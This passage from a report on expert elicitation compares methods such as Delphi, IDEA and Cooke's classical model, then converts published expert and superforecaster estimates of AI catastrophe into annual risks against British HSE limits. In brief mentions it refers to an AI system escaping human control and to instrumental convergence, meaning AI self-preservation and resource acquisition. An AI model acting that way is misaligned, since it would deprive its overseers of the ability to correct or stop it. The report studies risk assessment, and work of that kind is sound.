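| Cooke's classical model | Optional | Usually none | Yes, with seed questions | Weighted by test scores |

A one-off survey is cheap and can reach thousands of people, but its organisers never learn why a respondent gave a particular probability. Cooke and colleagues discourage mailing questionnaires to a long list of experts for this kind of work. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) strongly recommend the Delphi method to AI developers, partly because experts can take part remotely and anonymously.

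IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It developed from Delphi and gives discussion a larger role. In the version that *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* applies to natural resource management, each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, then a best estimate, and then states how confident they are that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. Asking for the extremes first is meant to stop people from fixing on one number. The group then sees and discusses everyone's answers, and each member answers again in private. The organisers don't ask for agreement and usually average the second answers.

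In a forecasting tournament, participants predict events whose outcomes will soon be known, and the organisers score them. The best-known example is a competition run by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. The winning team, Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, chose its superforecasters from more than 3,000 people based on their results. Many tournaments use the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The Brier score works well for elections and oil prices, but it barely separates forecasters of rare events. If no catastrophe occurs, someone who said 1% scores 0.0001 and someone who said 0.01% scores 0.00000001. Their probabilities differ by a factor of 100, but the difference in their scores is negligible compared with the scores on ordinary questions.

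### How Cooke's classical model scores experts

Roger Cooke's classical model, developed in the late 1980s, gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The test consists of seed questions from the experts' own field, whose answers the analyst knows or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert usually gives three numbers that the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. The true answer should fall in each outer bin 5% of the time and in each inner bin 45% of the time.

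Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. For N seed questions, let pₖ be the expected share of true values in bin k (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 or 0.05) and sₖ the actual share. The analyst calculates

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

T is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, which the analyst reads from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the mismatch.

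An expert could get a good calibration score with very wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score. The analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's numbers and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. If rₖ is the share of this interval that bin k occupies, the score for one question is

I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

The expert's information score is the average over all the seed questions. It is zero for an expert who spreads probability evenly over the interval and rises as the expert's ranges get narrower.

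An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst treats the weighted panel as one more expert, scores it on the same seed questions, and chooses the cut-off that gives the panel the best score.

Three imaginary experts answer ten questions, each with an interval from 0 to 100. Ana always gives 20, 50 and 80, while Ben and Carl always give 40, 50 and 60. The middle number is each expert's median, and the true values fall above and below it equally often.

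| Expert | True values outside the 90% range | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight without a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 of 10 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.125 | 51% |
| Ben | 4 of 10 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.116 | 48% |
| Carl | 6 of 10 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.002 | 1% |

Ben and Carl give the same answers, so the experts would need different sets of questions to get these results. Carl loses almost all his influence because he misses two more times than Ben. Ben's 90% ranges miss four times in ten, but they are so narrow that he gets nearly as much weight as Ana. A cut-off of 0.2 would remove both men, and the panel's estimate would be Ana's alone.

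### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Cooke's early tests of the model were too lenient. As *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* points out, they measured success by the same product of scores that determines the weights, calculated on the same seed questions. On that kind of test, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined.

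A fairer test is to set the weights using some of the seed questions and judge the result on the rest. Robert Clemen first tried this by leaving out one question at a time. He found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used the same method on larger samples. They found that performance weights did significantly better in one analysis, but found no significant difference in the next.

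Cooke objects that leaving out one question at a time is biased against his model. In his example, two experts give probabilities of 80% and 20% that a coin will land heads. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. But if the analyst leaves out one tail, the remaining tosses favour the expert who said 80%, and the combined forecast for tails falls to 32%. The analyst then tests this forecast on the tail that was left out, and the same thing happens with each head.

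Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the sample to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result this lopsided would be about 2 in 10 million.

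Performance weighting's advantage comes from narrower ranges, though. Colson and Cooke found that it doubled the information score, but equal weights were better calibrated on the held-out questions, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. A regulator may not want that trade, because a range that is too narrow can leave out the outcome the limit is meant to prevent. Cooke also devised the measure of success and co-wrote both studies.

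Other evidence doesn't depend on his measure. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues analyzed 75 million held-out predictions and found that the median from performance weights was closer to the truth than the median from equal weights 74% of the time. To test whether differences between experts were just luck, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study. If skill didn't matter, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts are better at this than others, and equal weighting ignores that.

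### Why seed questions for AI catastrophe are hard to write

Cooke and colleagues say that finding good seed questions in any field requires a deep dive into the subject, although a quantity that nobody can measure often suggests similar ones that have been measured. For example, an expert on ice sheets can estimate how much ice a glacier lost last year before estimating how much it will lose by 2100.

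Experts on AI risk could be tested on how well they predict things like an unreleased model's score on a test of hacking skill, or the number of serious incidents in a year. But predicting test scores well may have little to do with judging whether hackers will bring down a power grid, and even less with judging whether an AI system will escape human control. Much of the data is also either public, so the experts already know it, or secret, so the analyst can't get it.

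Catastrophes are also far out in the tail. Ten questions about 5th and 95th percentiles can reveal that an expert's ranges are much too narrow, but not whether the expert can tell a risk of 1% from one of 0.01%. Seed questions about rare events solve this only if there are many of them. If an expert says 1% for each of 20 independent events whose true probability is 5%, there is a 36% chance that none of them happens and the error goes unnoticed.

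The calibration formula assumes that the answers to the seed questions are independent, but Calleo points out that they may all depend on a common cause. This problem seems especially serious for AI. If AI progress speeds up unexpectedly, an expert's estimates of test scores, sales and incidents will probably all be too low together, and the expert will look badly calibrated because of one surprise. In Calleo's simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. For three real studies with related questions, his baseline estimates were that 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In his model, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions can carry more information than about 15 independent ones.

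### Pooling the answers

A panel can agree on a joint answer. SHELF, a protocol that Williams (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, compares with Cooke's model, works like this, with a facilitator to guide the discussion. Otherwise someone has to combine the answers with a formula. Three common choices for n experts with probabilities p₁ to pₙ are:

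- Arithmetic mean: p = (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n
- Median: the middle value when the answers are in order
- Geometric mean of odds: convert each probability to odds, oᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ), take o = (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and convert back with p = o / (1 + o)

Suppose five experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30%. The mean is 7.2%, the median is 1%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 0.74%. Changing one expert's answer at a time shows how much each combined estimate depends on that answer.

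| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 30% | 7.2% | 1% | 0.74% |
| Highest answer rises to 60% | 13.2% | 1% | 0.95% |
| Middle answer rises to 3% | 7.6% | 3% | 0.92% |
| Lowest answer falls to 0.0001% | 7.2% | 1% | 0.30% |

The mean is the right answer if one of the five experts is correct and nobody knows which. It also gives weight to a worried minority, which is sensible when ignoring a correct warning would be disastrous. But for rare events, the highest answer mostly determines the mean. The expert who said 30% contributes 6 of the 7.2 percentage points, and the mean would barely change if a colleague said 0.0001% instead of 0.01%. If the expert with the highest answer misread the question or drifted towards 1/n, most of the mean comes from that error.

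The median is robust against such errors. For the same reason, it doesn't reflect how high the highest estimates are, and two of these five experts think the risk is at least 5%. Medians for separate risks also can't be added to get the median for the combined risk. If one expert gives 10% to a pandemic and zero to a cyberattack, another gives the reverse, and a third gives zero to both, the median is zero for each risk but 10% for the two together.

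The geometric mean of odds suits experts who disagree by orders of magnitude, because it treats tenfold disagreements between small probabilities alike, whether between 0.01% and 0.1% or between 0.1% and 1%. It is also externally Bayesian, meaning that it gives the same result whether experts update on shared evidence before or after pooling. Suppose all five experts learn something that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Updating multiplies the odds by ten, and the pooled probability rises to 6.9% in either order. With the arithmetic mean, the result is 25% if they update first and 44% if they pool first.

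The geometric rule's weakness is that one extremely low answer can greatly reduce the result. An expert who says zero makes the pooled probability zero, whatever the others think. Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities instead of the odds causes another problem. Colson and Cooke note that for answers of 1% and 99%, it gives about 10%. It also gives about 10% for the probability that the event won't happen, so the two don't add up to 100%. Using the odds gives 50% for both.

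When experts give ranges, many analysts average the lower ends and the upper ends separately, which causes similar trouble. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the result is 5 to 6, a range that both experts consider unlikely and that is as narrow as either of theirs. Colson and Cooke report that combinations made this way failed a calibration test at the 5% level in 18 of 33 studies. Averaging the experts' full distributions avoids this error and preserves their disagreement.

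With equal weights, all three formulas also count every expert as a separate source of evidence. If the three lowest answers came from colleagues who relied on the same study, counting that study once would leave roughly one low answer and two high ones. If 0.1% replaced those three answers, the median would rise from 1% to 5% and the mean from 7.2% to 11.7%.

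## What experts have estimated for catastrophic AI outcomes

Published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 run from 0.01% to 21.5%. The lowest is forecasters' estimate of the chance of more than 800 million deaths, while the highest comes from experts who could count a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a worldwide loss of privacy as a catastrophe. The two panels were also made up of very different people, which matters nearly as much as the difference in the questions.

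### A tenth of humanity

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a standing panel called LEAP. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its members are experts (computer scientists, economists and technologists), superforecasters and members of the public.

In the panel's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Panellists answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert's answers:

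| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress increases the estimated risk roughly fivefold for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelvefold for 2030, though the institute describes the effect only as roughly fivefold. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some thought smaller disasters would come first and prompt protective laws.

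Each row of the table assumes a scenario, so neither is a forecast of what will happen. An overall probability also requires the chance of each scenario, which an earlier LEAP survey comes close to providing. In the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expected 23% of panellists to judge in 2030 that the rapid scenario had come closest to reality, 28% to choose the slow one, and 49% to choose a moderate one. If these shares are treated as probabilities, and the risk in the moderate scenario lies between the other two, the overall probability of catastrophe by 2050 is between 1.9% and 3.9%. This range is only a rough guide because a predicted share of panellists is not a probability. Critics pointed this out, and the institute reworded its report.

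The panel probably doesn't think the rapid scenario is the most likely. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. If AI progresses faster than the experts expect, their answers for the rapid scenario are more relevant.

The phrase "directly caused by AI" can also be interpreted in different ways. For the rapid scenario, the median expert estimated a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100, and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. Some experts wrote that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. Two experts who expect the same future, including a war in which both sides use AI to choose targets, could therefore give different answers.

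The institute's summary gives only the experts' medians for this question. For the much smaller event of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, it reports 62% for the median expert, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Superforecasters were more worried than the experts here, despite their reputation for being relaxed about AI. Panellists most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

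### The Delphi panel's one in five

Saeri and colleagues ran the three rounds of their Delphi survey between September and November 2025. They asked experts how likely each of the five levels of harm was over the next five years. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, has published the question online. Experts rated only risks in which they claimed expertise, so 120 of the 272 were eligible to rate dangerous capabilities and 34 to rate environmental harm.

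The experts answered once for "business as usual", with no new safeguards, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which companies and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for the five risks that Saeri and colleagues rank most severe.

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
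| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

With mitigations, the probability stayed above 10% for five of the 24 risks and at or above 5% for all of them. The experts evidently believed that ordinary precautions could remove almost half the risk from dangerous capabilities. It is unclear which precautions they had in mind, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

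The intervals show how much the averages might change if the organisers drew another panel of similar people. They don't allow for errors that the whole panel shares. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures only summarise belief, but a headline on the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. That wording suggests that the probabilities were measured.

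The averages may also be far above what a typical panellist believes. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most sharply about how much probability to put on catastrophe. If three quarters of a panel answered 5% and the rest 71%, the average would be 21.5% but the median would be 5%. The data are public, so readers can calculate the medians.

Recruitment probably pushed the answers up too. The organisers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other 109 or so respondents volunteered or responded to outreach through professional networks. Only specialists in a risk could rate it, and they may worry about it more than other experts do.

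### What the panel could count as catastrophic

The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, and experts were instructed to use the highest applicable level if several kinds were possible. An expert could therefore rate a risk as catastrophic because of its effect on privacy or democracy, even if they expected few deaths.

Some of the thresholds are lower than the word "catastrophic" suggests. For infrastructure, the scale's example is several countries without power. Spain and Portugal lost power for most of a day in April 2025, for reasons unrelated to AI, and an expert could reasonably have thought that an AI-assisted cyberattack might cause a similar outage.

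The estimate for environmental harm is strange in the other direction. The catastrophic level means devastation across a continent or worse, yet the experts gave it a 12% probability by 2030 even with mitigations. One reason Saeri and colleagues quote is that large models will keep consuming energy and putting pressure on resources, which is true but nowhere near continental devastation. At least some panellists seem to have used the catastrophic level to mean "very bad".

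### Did the five boxes raise the numbers?

The tendency towards an even split would move answers on this form towards 20%, close to the panel's figure for dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues gave everyone the same form, so this effect can't be tested directly, but the published averages allow a partial test.

Suppose the experts' real belief is p, and the form pulls them towards 20% with a weight w. The reported figure is then

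r = 20% × w + p × (1 − w)

If the even split has a weight of 25%, a reported 10% corresponds to a real belief of 6.7%, a reported 5% to zero, and a reported 21.5% to 22%. An even split can pull an average towards 20% but never above it, so it cannot have raised the highest figures. If the weight was the same for every risk, it can't have been much larger than 25%, because competition between developers scored 7% with mitigations, and a weight above 35% would make the experts' real belief about that risk negative.

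The rest of the distribution also differs from an even split. On a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), the average severity for dangerous capabilities was 3.49, compared with 3 for an even split. The points below the top box averaged about 3.1, compared with 2.5 if they had been spread evenly. The experts therefore favoured the upper half of the scale, though these averages don't show whether they were right to.

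The five boxes may well have increased the number of risks above the 10% mark, and they may explain why no risk, not even toxic content, fell below 5%. They don't explain why dangerous capabilities and weapons scored above 20%. The breadth of the top box, the use of averages and the choice of panel are more plausible explanations for those scores.

### A milder event with a similar probability

LEAP's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion provides a check on the Delphi result. The Delphi threshold of a million deaths is far above LEAP's 50, and the financial threshold is the same in both studies. So, apart from harms like loss of privacy, anything that counts as a catastrophe on the Delphi scale also counts for LEAP. A consistent group of experts would therefore have to give LEAP's event the higher probability.

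The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035, and that they gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2031. If the 2031 figure also assumes that the event happens, the experts' overall probability by 2031 is about 16% (25% of 62%). If the 2031 figure doesn't assume this, the probability is 25%.

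The Delphi panel's 21.5% falls between these two figures, although it covers only one of the 24 risks and its threshold, when measured in deaths, is 20,000 times higher. The probability of a catastrophe from any of the 24 must be at least as high as from the most likely one. If the five risks in the table above were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this joint probability and caution that the risks are probably correlated, so the figure for their panel lies between the probability of the most likely risk and 63%.

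Either the Delphi experts were much more worried than LEAP's, or much of their 21.5% came from losses of privacy, democracy and trust that LEAP did not ask about. The averages alone are not enough to separate the two explanations.

Saeri and colleagues argue that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. But the Metaculus question they cite has a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. Because that death toll is a thousand times smaller, agreement with the Metaculus forecast lends little support to a similar probability for a million deaths.

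### What AI researchers answered in 2023

The largest set of expert opinions comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at the main AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those contacted in late 2023. The survey included three slightly different questions about extinction.

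| What the researchers gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. A newspaper could truthfully report from the first row that AI researchers put the risk at 5% (the median) or 16% (the mean). DailyAI instead reported that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

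The second question is a special case of the first, since losing control of AI is only one way that it could cause extinction. Its probability should therefore be lower, but the median answer was twice as high. The two groups did not differ systematically because, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains, the organisers chose at random who saw which question, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. The median was most likely higher because mentioning loss of control made a frightening story easier to imagine. Adding a deadline of 100 years left the median unchanged. Many respondents were probably using a round number to express a general level of worry.

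A fourth question used five boxes, like the Delphi form. Researchers divided 100% among outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and the median for the worst box was again 5%. This is further evidence that using five boxes doesn't force people to answer 20%.

None of these results can be compared directly with a limit on deaths. "Disempowerment" could mean that everyone survives but AI systems make all the important decisions, and the survey doesn't show how much of the 5% is for that outcome.

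Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the survey's first question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. Kauk doesn't treat the answers as independent judgements, because the models probably learned them from texts that include the published polls. A regulator who counted them as new evidence would be counting the researchers' answers twice. More recently, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on frontier AI. This is a view about policy, and a regulator can't derive a probability of catastrophe from it.

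### Superforecasters and specialists

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best evidence on how much the choice of panel matters, because experts and superforecasters answered the same questions. It ran from June to October and covered nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant events they paid people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters.

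For AI alone, the medians were as follows.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' probability of extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters', but by 2100 it was only eight times as high. A limit for the next few years would therefore depend far more on the choice of panel than a limit for the century.

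The organisers had hoped that each side would persuade the other. Participants wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and had money at stake, but after four months neither group had moved the other much. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the institute's second attempt, in April and May 2023, with 22 people chosen for their disagreement: eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI. At the end, the sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%.

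The two groups had read each other's arguments, so ignorance of the other side's case can't be the main reason for the gap. That makes it less likely that better discussion will produce a single number. Averaging the two estimates isn't obviously right either, because if one group is roughly correct, the average is wrong by a wide margin.

Ezra Karger, who led the tournament, makes a more modest case for such forecasts in episode *#200* of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He compares them to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s, and wants to use them to track how people's beliefs about the risks change over time. A panel doesn't have to be accurate for this, as long as its errors stay about the same from one survey to the next.

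### Percentages and odds

The tournament's organisers also surveyed the public and found that estimates depended heavily on how the question was asked. People who answered in percentages gave human extinction a median probability of 5%. Others were first shown the odds of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in so many". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

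This test changed the format and the examples at the same time, so it can't show which had the larger effect. It also doesn't show that the lower answer is better, because examples of very rare events can lower an estimate just as a percentage scale can raise it. The test does suggest that most people have no particular number in mind for such an event before someone asks them.

Experts may be harder to sway because they have thought about the subject for longer, but the test did not include them. The tournament's background material on AI may have anchored their answers. It listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were 5%, and the experts' median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was also 5%. That may be a coincidence, since 5% is a popular round number, but it would be safer to show experts such a list only after they have answered.

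### The estimates side by side

| Study and year of survey | Who answered | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2030; 2100 | 0.01%; 2.13% (medians) |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Same | 2030; 2100 | 0.35%; 12% (medians) |
| LEAP, 2026, slow progress | Experts | Same | 2030; 2100 | 0.08%; 2% (medians) |
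| LEAP, 2026, rapid progress | Experts | Same | 2030; 2100 | 1%; 10% (medians) |
| LEAP, 2026 | Experts; superforecasters | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62%; 70% (medians) |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Specialists in dangerous capabilities | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm | Late 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 100 years | 5% (median); 14.4% (mean) |
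| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Sceptics; concerned group | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12%; 20% (medians) |

For 2030, the highest estimate is more than 2,000 times the lowest. The tournament's AI experts gave an estimate 35 times that of its superforecasters on the same question. The Delphi panel's estimate was about 60 times that of the AI experts, a gap that reflects a much milder event, a different panel, three more years of AI progress and the use of a mean.

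The four estimates for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 are closer together than the rest, and they form two pairs. The 2022 superforecasters' estimate (2.13%) is close to that of LEAP's experts for slow progress (2%), and the tournament's AI experts' estimate (12%) is close to that of LEAP's experts for rapid progress (10%). The pairs are also close for 2050. Perhaps the superforecasters had slow progress in mind in 2022 and the AI experts had rapid progress in mind, so that they disagreed mostly about how fast AI would advance and much less about how dangerous it would be at a given speed. The panels had different members and the match could be accidental, but because LEAP asks about each scenario separately, readers can see such a disagreement in its results.

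### Why the experts disagree

The adversarial collaboration also found a disagreement about timing. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes short of extinction, such as a collapse in population or wellbeing, the sceptics gave a probability of about 30% and the concerned group about 40%. Many sceptics evidently thought AI could lead to very bad outcomes, but expected this to take centuries. Nothing the participants could observe by 2030 was likely to close more than a small part of the gap between the two groups.

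Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) to see whether differences in their knowledge help explain their disagreement. He found two broad camps, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that self-preservation and acquiring resources would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. The experts least familiar with such ideas were the least concerned.

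Field's result has two possible explanations. Understanding the arguments may make people worried, in which case a panel of uninformed experts will underestimate the risk. Or people who are already worried may read more about AI safety, while those who find the idea far-fetched soon stop reading. A survey taken at a single time can't distinguish between these explanations. The adversarial collaboration is evidence against a simple version of the first, since its sceptics spent weeks on the arguments and remained sceptical.

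Self-selection is easiest to see in groups that people joined because they were worried about the risk. In an online poll of about 60 people who work on existential risk, the most common estimates for AI were between 20% and 29%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

Individuals' public estimates are even harder to use because their time frames and conditions differ. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists an estimate of about 50% for extinction, with no deadline, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also lists a reported 70% within three years, if nobody regulates or slows AI, from OpenAI's Marcus Williams. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave more than 10% within a decade, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton called 10% not unreasonable in remarks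 quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

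## Comparing the AI estimates with engineering limits

A regulator has to convert the experts' probabilities into one person's risk of death per year to compare them with the main British limits. The panels did not publish annual rates, and HSE has not applied its limits to AI, so the rates, ratios and verdicts here are this report's own, based on published figures.

### From a deadline to a yearly risk of death

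The first step converts a probability P over T years to an annual rate h:

h = −ln(1 − P) / T

If the annual rate h is constant, the chance of getting through T years without a catastrophe is e^(−hT). The formula sets this equal to 1 − P and solves for h. The result is almost the same as P divided by T when P is small, but noticeably higher when P is large. The Delphi panel's 21.5% over five years gives 4.8% a year, while simple division gives 4.3%.

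The second step is to multiply h by the fraction of people the catastrophe would kill, which gives the individual risk. The last step is to compare this risk with HSE's boundaries for the public, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year. The ALARP region lies between them.

For example, LEAP's median expert gave a 5% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress is rapid. The survey ended in June 2026, about 24.5 years before the end of 2050, so h is 0.0513 / 24.5, or 0.21% a year. If a tenth of humanity dies, each person's risk is 0.021% a year, or 1 in 4,800, which is about twice the limit.

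| AI progress | Deadline | Annual rate | Individual risk if 10% die | Individual risk if everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2030 | 0.018% | 1 in 56,000 | 1 in 5,600 |
| Slow | 2050 | 0.041% | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| Slow | 2100 | 0.027% | 1 in 37,000 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Rapid | 2030 | 0.22% | 1 in 4,500 | 1 in 450 |
| Rapid | 2050 | 0.21% | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 480 |
| Rapid | 2100 | 0.14% | 1 in 7,100 | 1 in 710 |

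With rapid progress, the risk is unacceptable in every row. With slow progress, it is in the ALARP region if a tenth of humanity dies and unacceptable if everyone does.

LEAP's question covers everything between those two death tolls, so whether the slow-progress scenario exceeds the limit depends on how many people the average catastrophe would kill. Forecasts from the 2022 tournament allow a rough estimate. For 2100, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction was 18% of their median probability of a catastrophe, and for the AI experts the share was 25%. Even if every catastrophe short of extinction killed only a tenth of humanity, the average catastrophe would kill 26% to 33%. Applied to LEAP's slow scenario, these fractions give an individual risk of about 1 in 20,000 for the 2030 deadline, 1 in 8,000 for 2050 and 1 in 13,000 for 2100. These risks are close enough to the limit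 that the uncertainty in the death toll could put them on either side of it.

### Slow or rapid progress

The evidence up to October 2026 is closer to the rapid scenario, at least for mental work. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos model by the time of the survey, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that some panellists took this as evidence that AI had become dangerously capable. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The breach of Hugging Face followed in July. These events provide little evidence about physical work, though, and the rapid scenario requires AI to match the best humans at that too.

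A regulator can conclude that the risk exceeds the limit without being sure which scenario is coming. Suppose only these two scenarios are possible and a catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of humanity. The combined risk by 2050 then exceeds the limit if the probability of the rapid scenario is above about 36%. The threshold is 40% for 2030 and 65% for 2100. If catastrophes kill more than a tenth of humanity on average, these thresholds are lower.

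Treating the scenario shares from the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey as probabilities gives an overall risk by 2050 of between 1.9% and 3.9%. If a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, the individual risk of death is between 1 in 13,000 and 1 in 6,200 a year, a range that again includes the limit.

### One limit for how many companies?

LEAP's estimates cover all AI systems, whereas HSE's limit applies to one plant. If three companies each contributed a third of the risk in the rapid case, each would impose an individual risk of about 1 in 14,000 by 2050, which is within the limit, but their combined risk would exceed it.

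American rules for rocket launches show how to prevent this. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. A regulator who licensed AI companies separately would likewise have to divide a total among them. This would be awkward because a company's share of the risk depends on what its competitors do, and a new entrant would reduce everyone else's allowance.

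*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests that where AI worsens an existing danger, such as biological attacks, the limit should usually apply to the increase in risk. Some disasters that experts attribute to AI might have happened without it. If such disasters made up half the probability in the rapid case, the individual risk by 2050 would be 1 in 9,700, still just above the limit, but the risk by 2100 would be 1 in 15,000, which is below it.

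### The choice of panel and pooling rule

According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the panels in the 2022 tournament stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, so the deadlines were about 8, 28 and 78 years away. For extinction caused by AI, the individual risk equals the annual rate.

| Deadline | Superforecasters | Verdict | AI experts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
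| 2030 | 1 in 8 million | Broadly acceptable | 1 in 41,000 | ALARP region |
| 2050 | 1 in 94,000 | ALARP region | 1 in 2,500 | Unacceptable |
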